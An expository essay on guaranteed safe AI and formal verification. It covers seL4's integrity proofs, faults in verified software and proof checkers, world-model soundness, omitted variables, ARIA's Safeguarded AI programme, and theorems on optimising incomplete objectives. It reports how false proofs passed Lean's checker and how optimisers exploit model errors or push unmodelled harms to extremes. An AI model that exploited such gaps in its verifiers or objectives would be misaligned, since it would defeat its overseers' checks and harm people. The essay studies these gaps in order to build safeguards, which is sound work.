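A frame condition limits which parts of the state someone may change. Security researchers often want to know instead whether one user's actions can affect what another user observes. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined *non-interference*, the absence of any such effect, in 1982.

Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users of a system, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. G does not interfere with an observer v if, for every w:

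what v observes after w = what v observes after purge(w)

Suppose Alice and Bob store files on the same disk. Alice can create and delete her own files without interfering with Bob, as long as he cannot see the changes. But if she fills the disk, Bob's next attempt to save a file will fail. It would have succeeded in the purged sequence, which omits her commands, so Alice interferes with Bob. A frame condition that let her modify only her own files would not have caught this, because she never touched his.

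The definition covers endlessly many sequences of commands in one line, just as the frame rule covers endlessly many assertions. It also relies on a list of what the observer can observe. If that list includes error messages but not response times, Alice can make Bob's programs run ten times slower without interfering with him under the definition.

### The seL4 integrity theorem

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system kernel that provides a few basic services such as memory management and communication between programs. Its developers had already proved that its C code correctly implements its specification. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues (2011), in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, then proved an upper bound on what each part of a system running on seL4 can change.

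The designer of the system first groups its programs and memory into components and writes a *policy*. The policy is a graph whose arrows show what authority each component has over the others, such as the authority to write to its memory or send it messages. Suppose the kernel is carrying out a call for component A, and the call takes the system from state s to state s′. The property that Sewell and colleagues call integrity requires three things:

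- For every kernel object, the change from s to s′ is one that the policy allows A to make.
- The same is true for every address in user memory.
- The same is true for every entry in the kernel's record of how access rights derive from one another.

Eight rules define the allowed changes to kernel objects. One lets A change anything that belongs to A, and another lets any object stay as it was. A third lets A fill the registers of a thread (a running program) and set it running if the thread is waiting for a message on a channel where A has authority to send. Any change that none of the eight rules allows is a violation.

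By the integrity theorem, every kernel call satisfies this property. For example, A cannot use the kernel to alter another component's private memory, take away its access rights, or change the registers of a thread that is not waiting for A's message. The property is transitive, so if it holds from s to s′ and from s′ to s″, it holds from s to s″. The bound therefore covers any number of calls A makes in a row.

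This bound alone would not stop A from first acquiring the authority to write somewhere and then writing there. Sewell and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, *authority confinement*: no kernel call gives A authority beyond what the policy allows.

Sewell and colleagues give the example of a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different security classifications, without letting information flow between them. The device contains a router that runs Linux, which has millions of lines of code, too many to realistically verify. The theorem limits what the router can change, and nobody has to read the router's code to establish that limit. They describe the limit as a framing condition for verifying the rest of the system.

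The device also contains a small router manager that replaces the router whenever the user switches networks. The manager has access to every network and nearly complete control over the router. The theorem applies only to components without such control over others, so engineers must verify the manager's behaviour separately.

The theorem also attributes each change to the component that makes it. If another component sends the manager a message and the manager responds by disconnecting a network, the disconnection counts as the manager's change. The bound covers what a component writes, but not what other components do in response.

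The two proofs took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Sewell and colleagues found nothing in seL4 that broke the integrity property, but they restricted the policies the theorem covers. They concede that the bounds are fairly coarse, since a component may change anything that belongs to it in any way.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

The developers publish their assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs take the following for granted:

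- About 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The code that manages the processor's caches and address translation is correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved.

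The last assumption is that only the processor and its memory management unit access memory directly, as in the model. A device such as a network card can violate this through direct memory access (DMA), which lets it write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty DMA device could overwrite the kernel itself, and no rule about kernel calls would prevent this because no kernel call takes place. The developers therefore require anyone who uses such a device to verify its driver as well.

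Only the proof of confidentiality, which is about reading rather than writing, further assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers add, "We know this not to be the case." Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind seL4, present a non-interference theorem for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code and note that it does not cover timing channels.

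A timing channel can arise when two programs take turns on one processor. The first program's activity determines which data is in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used values. The second program can time its own reads and infer something about what the first program did. The proof does not cover this channel because it omits time as a variable, so it treats two runs as identical if they differ only in how long they take.

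Sison (2026) reports that work continues on adding protection against timing channels to the seL4 proofs. Hardware is part of the obstacle, because earlier tests of x86 and ARM processors found no instruction for clearing much of the state that programs leave inside the processor. This made some channels impossible to close. Timing channels do not affect the integrity theorem, since a program that leaks information through its timing does not write to another program's memory by doing so.

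A published list of assumptions lets reviewers concentrate on a few specific items instead of the whole kernel, but it is harder to be sure the list is complete. For virtual memory, seL4's developers write that readers have to trust them to have found all the necessary conditions, because the proof checker does not force them to do so.

### Faults in verified software

Such assumptions can fail in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and that came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, writing test cases, and using a tool to cause faults that a real environment can produce, such as duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes.

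| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code for communication | 5 | Chapar accepted a duplicate packet and overwrote newer data with older data |
| Unverified code for disk operations | 3 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Limits on memory and packet size | 3 | Verdi ran out of stack memory when one server was more than 500,000 requests behind |
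| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tool could accept an incorrect program if it ran with incompatible libraries |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The first three rows make up the *shim layer*, the thin layer through which the verified code uses the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. The stack overflow occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The function was correct, but the proof did not cover how much stack memory it would use.

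To show that the gap in IronFleet's specification mattered, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that, as they understood it, the property they set out to prove did not include handling each request exactly once.

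The zero in the table is good evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching, and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They found such bugs to be common in mature systems without proofs. But they studied only three verified systems, all research prototypes, and caution against generalising from 16 bugs.

An earlier test of compilers had a similar result. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning.

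One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert's unverified front end that made it produce wrong code. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model set no limit, so CompCert generated numbers that were too large. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, caught the error.

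Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found none of the bugs in its verified middle stages that they had found in every other compiler. CompCert's main developer responded to their reports by extending the proof to more of the front end.

Reports from 2026 mostly follow the same pattern. One concerns lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Its main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent then bombarded the program with altered inputs for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code but two faults elsewhere:

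- Nobody had verified the code that reads ZIP archives. A file of 156 bytes could crash the program by claiming to contain several exabytes of data.
- The Lean runtime, which supports every program written in Lean, miscalculated the size of very large arrays. It added 24 to a number close to 2⁶⁴, the total wrapped round to about 23, and the program could then write far more data than the 23 bytes it had reserved.

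The second fault is more serious, since every Lean program relies on the runtime. It also breaks locality, because a command that should fill one array can overwrite the memory next to it.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises libcrux, a verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. The library used unverified substitute code on processors without built-in instructions for the SHA-3 standard. This code computed wrong results, so computers with different processors could fail to agree on an encryption key until Cryspen fixed the code.

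In a later post, Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs inside the verified part of libcrux, two in the mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof. If Symbolic Software is right, this case doesn't fit the pattern in the other studies.

Proof checkers have also had faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The release notes of Lean (2026) trace the error to the kernel, the core program that checks every proof, which could accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. The developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say they had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a short example.

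A second checker, nanoda, did not have this fault. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the fault in Lean's kernel and a separate fault in nanoda, so two independent checkers could have accepted the same false theorem.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's check marks beside an absurdly short proof of that theorem. The error was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string, not in the kernel this time.

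These checker faults matter for guaranteed safe AI, which relies on a trusted program to check proofs from an untrusted system. They are less worrying than gaps in the assumptions, because once someone has a false proof, the developers can find the faulty line in the checker and fix it for everyone. A missing assumption about a network or a disk affects one particular system, and nothing in that system's proof shows that the assumption is missing.

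### Closed states and local actions

A list of non-effects could not replace the frame rule or the integrity theorem, because nobody knows in advance what else will be in memory when a program runs. A general rule can cover all the non-effects if two conditions hold. First, the state must be closed, meaning that the rule's "every" includes everything that can change. Verdi's proof did not meet this condition, since its stack memory was outside the model. Second, actions must be local, so that each one changes nothing beyond its footprint, whatever surrounds it. This condition fails on a computer with a faulty network card that writes directly to memory.

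Software comes close to meeting both conditions because engineers built it that way. Memory has a known set of cells, and an instruction specifies the cell it writes to. But the air in a greenhouse does not divide into separate cells. Suppose a modeller gives the heater a footprint of temperature, humidity and fuel, and chooses "the air is safe to breathe" as R. The frame rule would imply that the air is still safe in the morning, even though the burner and the workers share it.

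## What does a proof over a world model say about what the model omits?

A programmer can rely on commands that change only the memory they name. Actions in a greenhouse come with no such guarantee, so a proof about a greenhouse has to rely on the world model for what each action leaves unchanged. In the paper that defined guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors set out what that model must contain.

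### What the definition requires

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set three conditions:

- The safety specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, it *overapproximates* them, meaning that it predicts a range of outcomes wide enough to include the real one.

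The verifier cannot check whether the model covers all the relevant effects. In the paper's formal definition, the verifier takes a policy (the rule by which the AI chooses actions) and a world model as inputs, and computes how well the policy meets the specification in that model. The real greenhouse is not an input, so people have to compare the model with it themselves.

The definition is also limited by the words "relevant to the specification". If the greenhouse specification limits only temperature and humidity, carbon monoxide is not relevant to it, and a model without the gas can satisfy the definition. A specification that no worker may come to harm would make the gas relevant. But someone would have to define harm in the model's terms, and a definition of harm that used only temperature, humidity and fuel could not mention poisoning. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm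 is hard to formalise. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as harm must be incomplete.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
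|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models written by humans |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
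| 4 | Models of real phenomena, formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know or can control the surroundings. For economies, ecosystems and human users, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI will have to learn or generate the models. A single system can combine a strict model of its sensors with a looser one of the people around it.

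At level 3, finding an omission depends on the experts who audit the model. The question doesn't arise at level 5, where a guarantee must hold in every possible world, but few useful physical guarantees do. No heating plan keeps a crop warm in every possible world, for example, though a sorting program can return its list in order in all of them.

A level 4 model can still omit carbon monoxide. The gas obeys the laws of physics, but the model is an abstraction of physics, and a sound abstraction can leave the gas out. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that present theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. They expect the main difficulty to be the immense amount of computation.

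### Sound abstraction

The paper's definition compares a real system with a simpler model of it:

- X is the set of real states, and f : X → ΔX gives the probabilities of the next real state.
- A is the set of the model's states, and g : A → ΔA gives the probabilities of its next state.
- a : X → P(A) gives, for each real state, the set of model states that can represent it.

The model is a *sound abstraction* if

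f ; a ⪯ a ; g

The semicolon means "and then". On the left, the real system takes a step and we then describe the result in the model's terms. On the right, we first describe the present state in the model's terms and then let the model take a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows for everything on the left. If we ignore probabilities and let f and g give sets of possible next states, the condition becomes, for every real state x:

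a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x))

Suppose a model of the greenhouse records the temperature to the nearest degree. The real temperature is 18.3°C and could fall to anything between 16.8°C and 17.9°C in the next hour, which the model would record as 17 or 18. A model that allows 16, 17 or 18 is sound but not exact, while one that allows only 17 is unsound because it leaves out 18.

If the condition holds at every step, the model's predictions include everything the real system can do, as described in the model's terms. So any temperature limit that holds throughout the model also holds in the greenhouse.

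Suppose a keeps only the temperature, humidity and fuel of each real state. The model can still be sound. A burner short of air gives off less heat, so the range of predicted temperatures must extend low enough to include that case, but the model needs no variable for carbon monoxide. Soundness guarantees that the model's predictions about its own variables include the true values, but it doesn't restrict which variables the model has.

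### Keeping a value or taking any value

If the model does include carbon monoxide, its modeller still has to decide what happens to the gas when no rule mentions it. Let C(k) be its concentration at step k. Inertia gives C(k+1) = C(k), so the gas stays at its starting level. The widest overapproximation lets C(k+1) be any number from zero upwards. The choice determines what the verifier can prove:

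| Carbon monoxide in the model | Specification limits the gas | Specification does not mention the gas |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its value | Proof succeeds, but may be false of the real greenhouse | Proof can succeed, with no limit on the gas |
| May take any value | Proof fails | Proof can succeed, with no limit on the gas |
| Absent | Nobody can state the limit | Proof can succeed, with no limit on the gas |

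Overapproximation is therefore the safer default for a variable that both the model and the specification contain. If the modelers don't know how much gas the burner produces, the proof fails and someone has to find out. With inertia, the plan is certified despite that gap in their knowledge. Neither default helps when the model and the specification both omit the gas.

Letting everything take any value would be sound but useless, because no plan could pass. A modeller needs bounds that are both true and narrow enough to prove something. Suppose tests show that with the vents shut, the gas rises by at most 5 parts per million an hour, whatever the state of the burner:

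C(k+1) ≤ C(k) + 5

Starting from zero, the gas could reach 60 parts per million in 12 hours. If the limit is 30, the verifier rejects the plan that keeps the vents shut all night, and the AI has to find one that opens them within six hours.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) applies the same idea to viruses. Predicting how often an infected person will cough would take an impossible amount of computation. But Ammann argues that we can show a virus cannot infect people at all by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and finding no pair that could let the virus in. Because this check overapproximates, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. A virus that destroys crops could still pass, because the specification concerns only human cells.

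Human behaviour is harder to bound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the set is too small, the model is unsound, and if it includes everything a person could do, few plans will meet the safety requirement.

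### Missing arrows and missing variables

Models at levels 2 and 3 are causal models, which have an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. Each variable has an equation that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it, plus a noise term for everything else that affects it.

If the greenhouse modeller forgets that burning gas releases water, the model will have no arrow from the heater to humidity. Leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct effect, much like the completeness assumption in logic. The grower can test this assumption by replacing the gas heater with an electric one of the same power. If the heater affected humidity only through temperature, the humidity readings would stay the same, but they will change because the electric heater releases no water.

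When carbon monoxide itself is missing, there is no arrow to test. Whether its absence affects the rest of the model depends on where the missing variable would stand:

- **A common cause.** Wind draws both heat and moisture out through gaps in the walls. A model that omits the wind and treats the noise in temperature and humidity as independent will make errors in the two that rise and fall together. Past records can reveal this.
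- **An intermediate step.** Shutting the vents reduces the oxygen, which reduces the heat from the burner. The model can omit oxygen and still be right about temperature if it includes a direct arrow from the vents to temperature.
- **A pure effect.** Carbon monoxide has no appreciable effect on the temperature, humidity or fuel.

For a pure effect, probability theory shows why the omission is so hard to detect. Let t, h, f and c be the temperature, humidity, fuel and carbon monoxide. Adding up the probabilities over every value of c gives:

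Σ P(t, h, f, c | plan) = P(t, h, f | plan)

The model without carbon monoxide therefore makes exactly the same predictions about temperature, humidity and fuel as the model with it, so no one could tell the two models apart using data on those three variables, however much they collected. Many harms are close to pure effects in this sense. For example, a worker's poisoning does not change how warm the greenhouse is.

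### How model errors accumulate

A model can also be wrong about the variables it contains. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that meets the specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. At each later step, it is right with probability at least 1 − ε if it was right at every earlier step, so the probabilities multiply. The product is a lower bound on the probability that the plan is safe, because a plan may be safe even if the model is wrong.

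Small errors add up over long plans. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each step is an hour, that plan lasts nearly 14 months. The bound for a single 12-hour night is about 99.9%. Guaranteeing 99% over 10,000 steps would require an ε of about one in a million.

Nobody knows ε for an omitted variable. Engineers could estimate the error rate for temperature by comparing predictions with readings, but the model makes no predictions about carbon monoxide. Even if ε for temperature and humidity were zero, and the plan were therefore certain to meet the specification, the workers could still be poisoned. If the specification were instead that no worker comes to harm, ε would have to include the chance of harm from anything the model omits, which engineers couldn't estimate from temperature readings.

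The error rate may also depend on the plan. Suppose the model is wrong in one hour out of 10,000 with the vents open, but one hour out of ten with them shut. A grower who has always opened the vents at night would have records supporting the 99.9% bound. But for a plan that keeps the vents shut for 12 hours, the true bound would be 0.9¹², or about 28%.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue against relying on tests alone. They warn that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change after testing.

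### The dispute over physical systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues. They argued that building AI systems to provably meet human requirements would soon be technically feasible, and that it was the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds object to both papers.

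Dickson argues that proofs apply to mathematical models, which are at best simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example, as Ammann quotes it, is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely or that a short circuit would not stop the computer. Dickson also argues that proofs about the physical world would need detailed data on its initial state.

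Ammann replies that a sound model does not need exact initial data, because it can start from a range of possible states. Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, adds that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, since a specification may allow a small probability of harm. These are good answers to the objection that models are imprecise, but they do not address omitted variables. For example, allowing a wider range of temperatures does not account for a gas that the model leaves out.

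Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that using a world model just shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not matter.

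One proposal he criticizes is Tegmark and Omohundro's for DNA synthesis machines, which he takes to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. He points out that biologists recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and that they have little idea what it does. Nobody could have included this RNA in a model before it was discovered.

Omohundro has replied that, in his and Tegmark's proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would not have to work out which ones are safe. The proof would show only that the machine makes nothing outside the list. This is much easier to prove than the safety of a sequence, because the list is closed, as a computer's memory is. But the safety of the sequences would then depend on the board's judgement, which the proof does not cover.

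*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) suggests designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick, which would be a more direct test of proofs about physical objects. In a comment on the proposal, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would attempt it by the end of 2026 or that the attempt would fail. The proof would have to cover every method of picking, including those not yet invented, because a proof that covered only known tools would not rule out picking the lock with a new one.

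Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include uncertainty about itself, which the verifier takes into account, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. Their example is the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound, but this does not help with an omitted variable because ε is unknown.

The second is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, so if such AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This may be true of an AI that deliberately seizes power, but it does not apply to accidental harm, because the greenhouse system can poison workers without any model of them.

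Their third reply is that every strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions that may be wrong, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. A regulator can then challenge them. This helps with anything explicit in the model, including each missing arrow, but it helps less with a missing variable, because a list of what the model contains does not show what it lacks. Still, someone who reads "temperature, humidity, fuel" may ask where the exhaust goes, and that omission would be harder to notice in a black-box simulator. The threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends could supply the missing variables, so it is better seen as part of building a world model than as an alternative.

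Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields with solid science and little chaos, such as managing power grids and supply chains, and does not think it is promising for chatbots.

### Why Safeguarded AI turned to cybersecurity

ARIA originally set out to test these ideas by building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems. Its guarantees were meant to resemble those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Work began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and had three parts: a platform for models and proofs, machine learning, and real-world applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme had £59 million, and nine teams were to work on the applications part.

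The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities that the machine-learning part was meant to develop seemed likely to arrive without it. ARIA therefore stopped selecting a team for that part shortly before applications closed. Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the platform. ARIA also widened the platform's scope beyond controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware.

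ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of physical applications, but existing projects would continue to their scheduled end. It had wanted these projects to demonstrate a way to deploy AI with far less risk than a general-purpose chat interface. According to Ammann's programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director by the time of the May 2026 thesis, which made cybersecurity the first focus. Her further reason for the change is that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Dalrymple had also argued that AI might change society sooner than expected, and that work on information technology gets results faster.

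None of these reasons is that physical world models had failed, but the new focus avoids much of the difficulty with omitted variables. Ammann's programme argues in its May 2026 call for proposals that the attack surface of "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending bits to a machine, is "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". This excludes attacks that trick staff, exploit misconfigured systems, compromise suppliers or use physical side channels. The programme estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

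The programme is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In similar work, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) presents a method in which AI writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. The method succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

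ARIA acknowledges in its call for proposals that even in cybersecurity, a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real ways to attack. It therefore also sought an independent team to spend one week of every eight-week cycle trying to break the verified systems.

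## Does optimisation push a plan towards effects nobody mentioned?

How much omitted variables matter for safety depends on how often plans disturb them. An AI system searches the plans that would pass verification for the one that does best on its objective, rather than picking one at random, and this search may favour plans with large effects outside the model.

### Russell's remark

Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he writes, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, he adds that making the system better at decisions does not help, because "better" means better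 by its own objective. Russell was writing in the discussion that followed Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, an essay in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the danger lies in devices that can do physical harm, such as armed drones, and hardly at all in the algorithms that run them. Russell located the danger in the algorithms' decisions.

Russell's "unconstrained variables" also include omitted ones, such as carbon monoxide in the greenhouse. He offers no proof, but the mechanism is simple. If changing an ignored variable improves the objective even slightly, an optimiser will keep changing it until something else stops it.

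### The cheapest vent setting

Some made-up numbers for the greenhouse show how this works. Let v be the vent opening, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open), and suppose that:

- The heater burns 1 + 4v kilograms of fuel an hour, because open vents let heat escape.
- The greenhouse exchanges 10 + 190v cubic metres of air an hour with the outside, since some air leaks through gaps even when the vents are shut.
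- Each kilogram of fuel gives off 0.4 grams of carbon monoxide.

The concentration is steady when the air leaving the greenhouse carries off as much gas as the burner adds. If the air coming in is clean, the steady concentration in milligrams per cubic metre is the hourly emission divided by the hourly air exchange:

C(v) = 400(1 + 4v) / (10 + 190v)

| Vent opening v | Fuel (kg per hour) | Air exchange (m³ per hour) | Carbon monoxide emitted (mg per hour) | Steady concentration (mg per m³) |
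|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 200 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 105 | 1,200 | 11.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 48 | 720 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 29 | 560 | 19.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 400 | 40 |

Shutting the vents cuts both fuel and emissions to a fifth, but it cuts air exchange to a twentieth, so the concentration quadruples.

If temperature and humidity stay within their limits at every v, the verifier would certify any setting, and the fuel objective alone decides between them. Fuel use is lowest at v = 0, where the concentration is highest, so a planner that minimises fuel produces the worst case every time. If the planner instead chose v at random, its certificate would be equally valid, but the concentration would average about 13 and exceed 30 only about 2% of the time.

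Most of the harm comes when the vents are nearly closed. Closing them from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.4 kilograms of fuel an hour and raises the concentration by less than 0.2. Closing them from 0.1 to 0 raises it by more than 20, but the two steps look equally good in the model because they save the same amount of fuel.

In a small greenhouse of 50 cubic metres that starts with clean air, carbon monoxide would reach about 36 milligrams per cubic metre after 12 hours with the vents shut. The real figure could be higher, because a burner short of oxygen gives off more carbon monoxide per kilogram of fuel, and the calculation does not include this.

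### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when optimising an incomplete objective must end badly. In their model, a robot changes the world on behalf of a human who cares about L attributes and wants more of each:

- U(s) is the human's utility in state s. It is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- C(s) ≤ 0 is a limit on resources. C is also continuous and increases with every attribute, so the attributes compete.
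- Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.
- The robot's objective, or *proxy*, depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. It is continuous and increases with each of them, and the robot pushes it towards its highest feasible value.

Their first theorem is close to Russell's remark. If the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. This would improve the proxy, so the state would not be final.

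An unmentioned attribute can reach its lowest value without causing harm, so the second theorem adds conditions under which the outcome is bad. It assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is *compact* (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. Then optimising any incomplete proxy of this kind takes utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

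The proof extends the same exchange. Because the set is compact, it contains a state with the highest proxy value in the set. Lowering an unmentioned attribute of that state and raising a mentioned one gives a feasible state with a higher proxy value than any in the set. A robot that approaches the highest feasible proxy value must therefore leave the set, and outside it utility is below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set is not compact for some u, there is a proxy that the robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to at least u.

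A small example shows how much utility can be lost for a tiny gain in the proxy. Let the attributes be x and y, with utility U = x + y and the resource limit eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. The world starts at x = y = 0, so utility is 0. The proxy counts only x, which the robot can raise only by lowering y. The resource limit keeps x below ln 2, about 0.693. When y is −5, x can reach about 0.690, and utility is −4.31. Lowering y to −10 raises x by only another 0.003, but utility falls to −9.31.

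The theorem describes what happens in the limit, but an incomplete objective can help at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a content recommendation system for a human who cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. When the proxy objective includes only the first two, total utility rises, levels off, and then falls below where it started. Using any other pair of attributes also ends in a loss.

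### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem assumes that an unmentioned attribute can become very bad. In the greenhouse calculation, the concentration never exceeds 40, so whether the outcome is a disaster depends on how harmful that level is. The theorem also assumes that the attributes compete for resources. Repainting the heater saves no fuel, so a planner minimising fuel has no reason to do it.

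Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss by changing how the robot works. In one, the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. They concede that keeping every such attribute fixed is difficult when the attributes are numerous and unknown. Impact penalties are an attempt to approximate this approach.

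The other way is for the human to update the proxy regularly, choosing the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. This works if the robot changes the world slowly enough and never lowers an attribute without gaining something for the proxy. If the robot may waste resources, the human's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. But in this model the human sees the whole state of the world before each update. The grower cannot see carbon monoxide, so reviewing the plan every morning would not by itself lead anyone to add it.

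A modest target seems to offer another way out, since the theorem concerns a robot that always wants more. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tests this idea on an AI that tries to produce exactly 15 widgets. If v is the number produced and the reward is −(v − 15)², the expected reward is:

−variance(v) − (average(v) − 15)²

An ordinary production plan can bring the second term to zero. But random events keep the variance above zero, so the AI still gains by controlling whatever might disturb production, including its suppliers. In the greenhouse, a planner told to hold the temperature at exactly 18°C might shut the vents to keep out gusts of wind, even if fuel were free.

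### Planning inside the verified model

How a plan disturbs an omitted variable depends on the information that guides the search. A planner that uses only the verified model, which omits carbon monoxide, cannot choose actions for their effect on the gas. Suppose two greenhouses differ only in their burners, one giving off 0.4 grams of carbon monoxide per kilogram of fuel and the other 0.04. The model is the same for both, so the planner shuts the vents in both. The steady concentration is then 40 in the first and 4 in the second. The harm is a by-product of an extreme vent setting that the grower may never have tried.

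Such a planner can also exploit errors in the variables that the model does contain. Suppose a flaw in the model makes one plan in 10,000 look far better than it is. A search through 100 plans has a 99% chance of missing every such plan, so it will probably choose a good plan. A search through 100,000 plans will almost certainly find several of the overrated ones and choose one of them, because they score highest.

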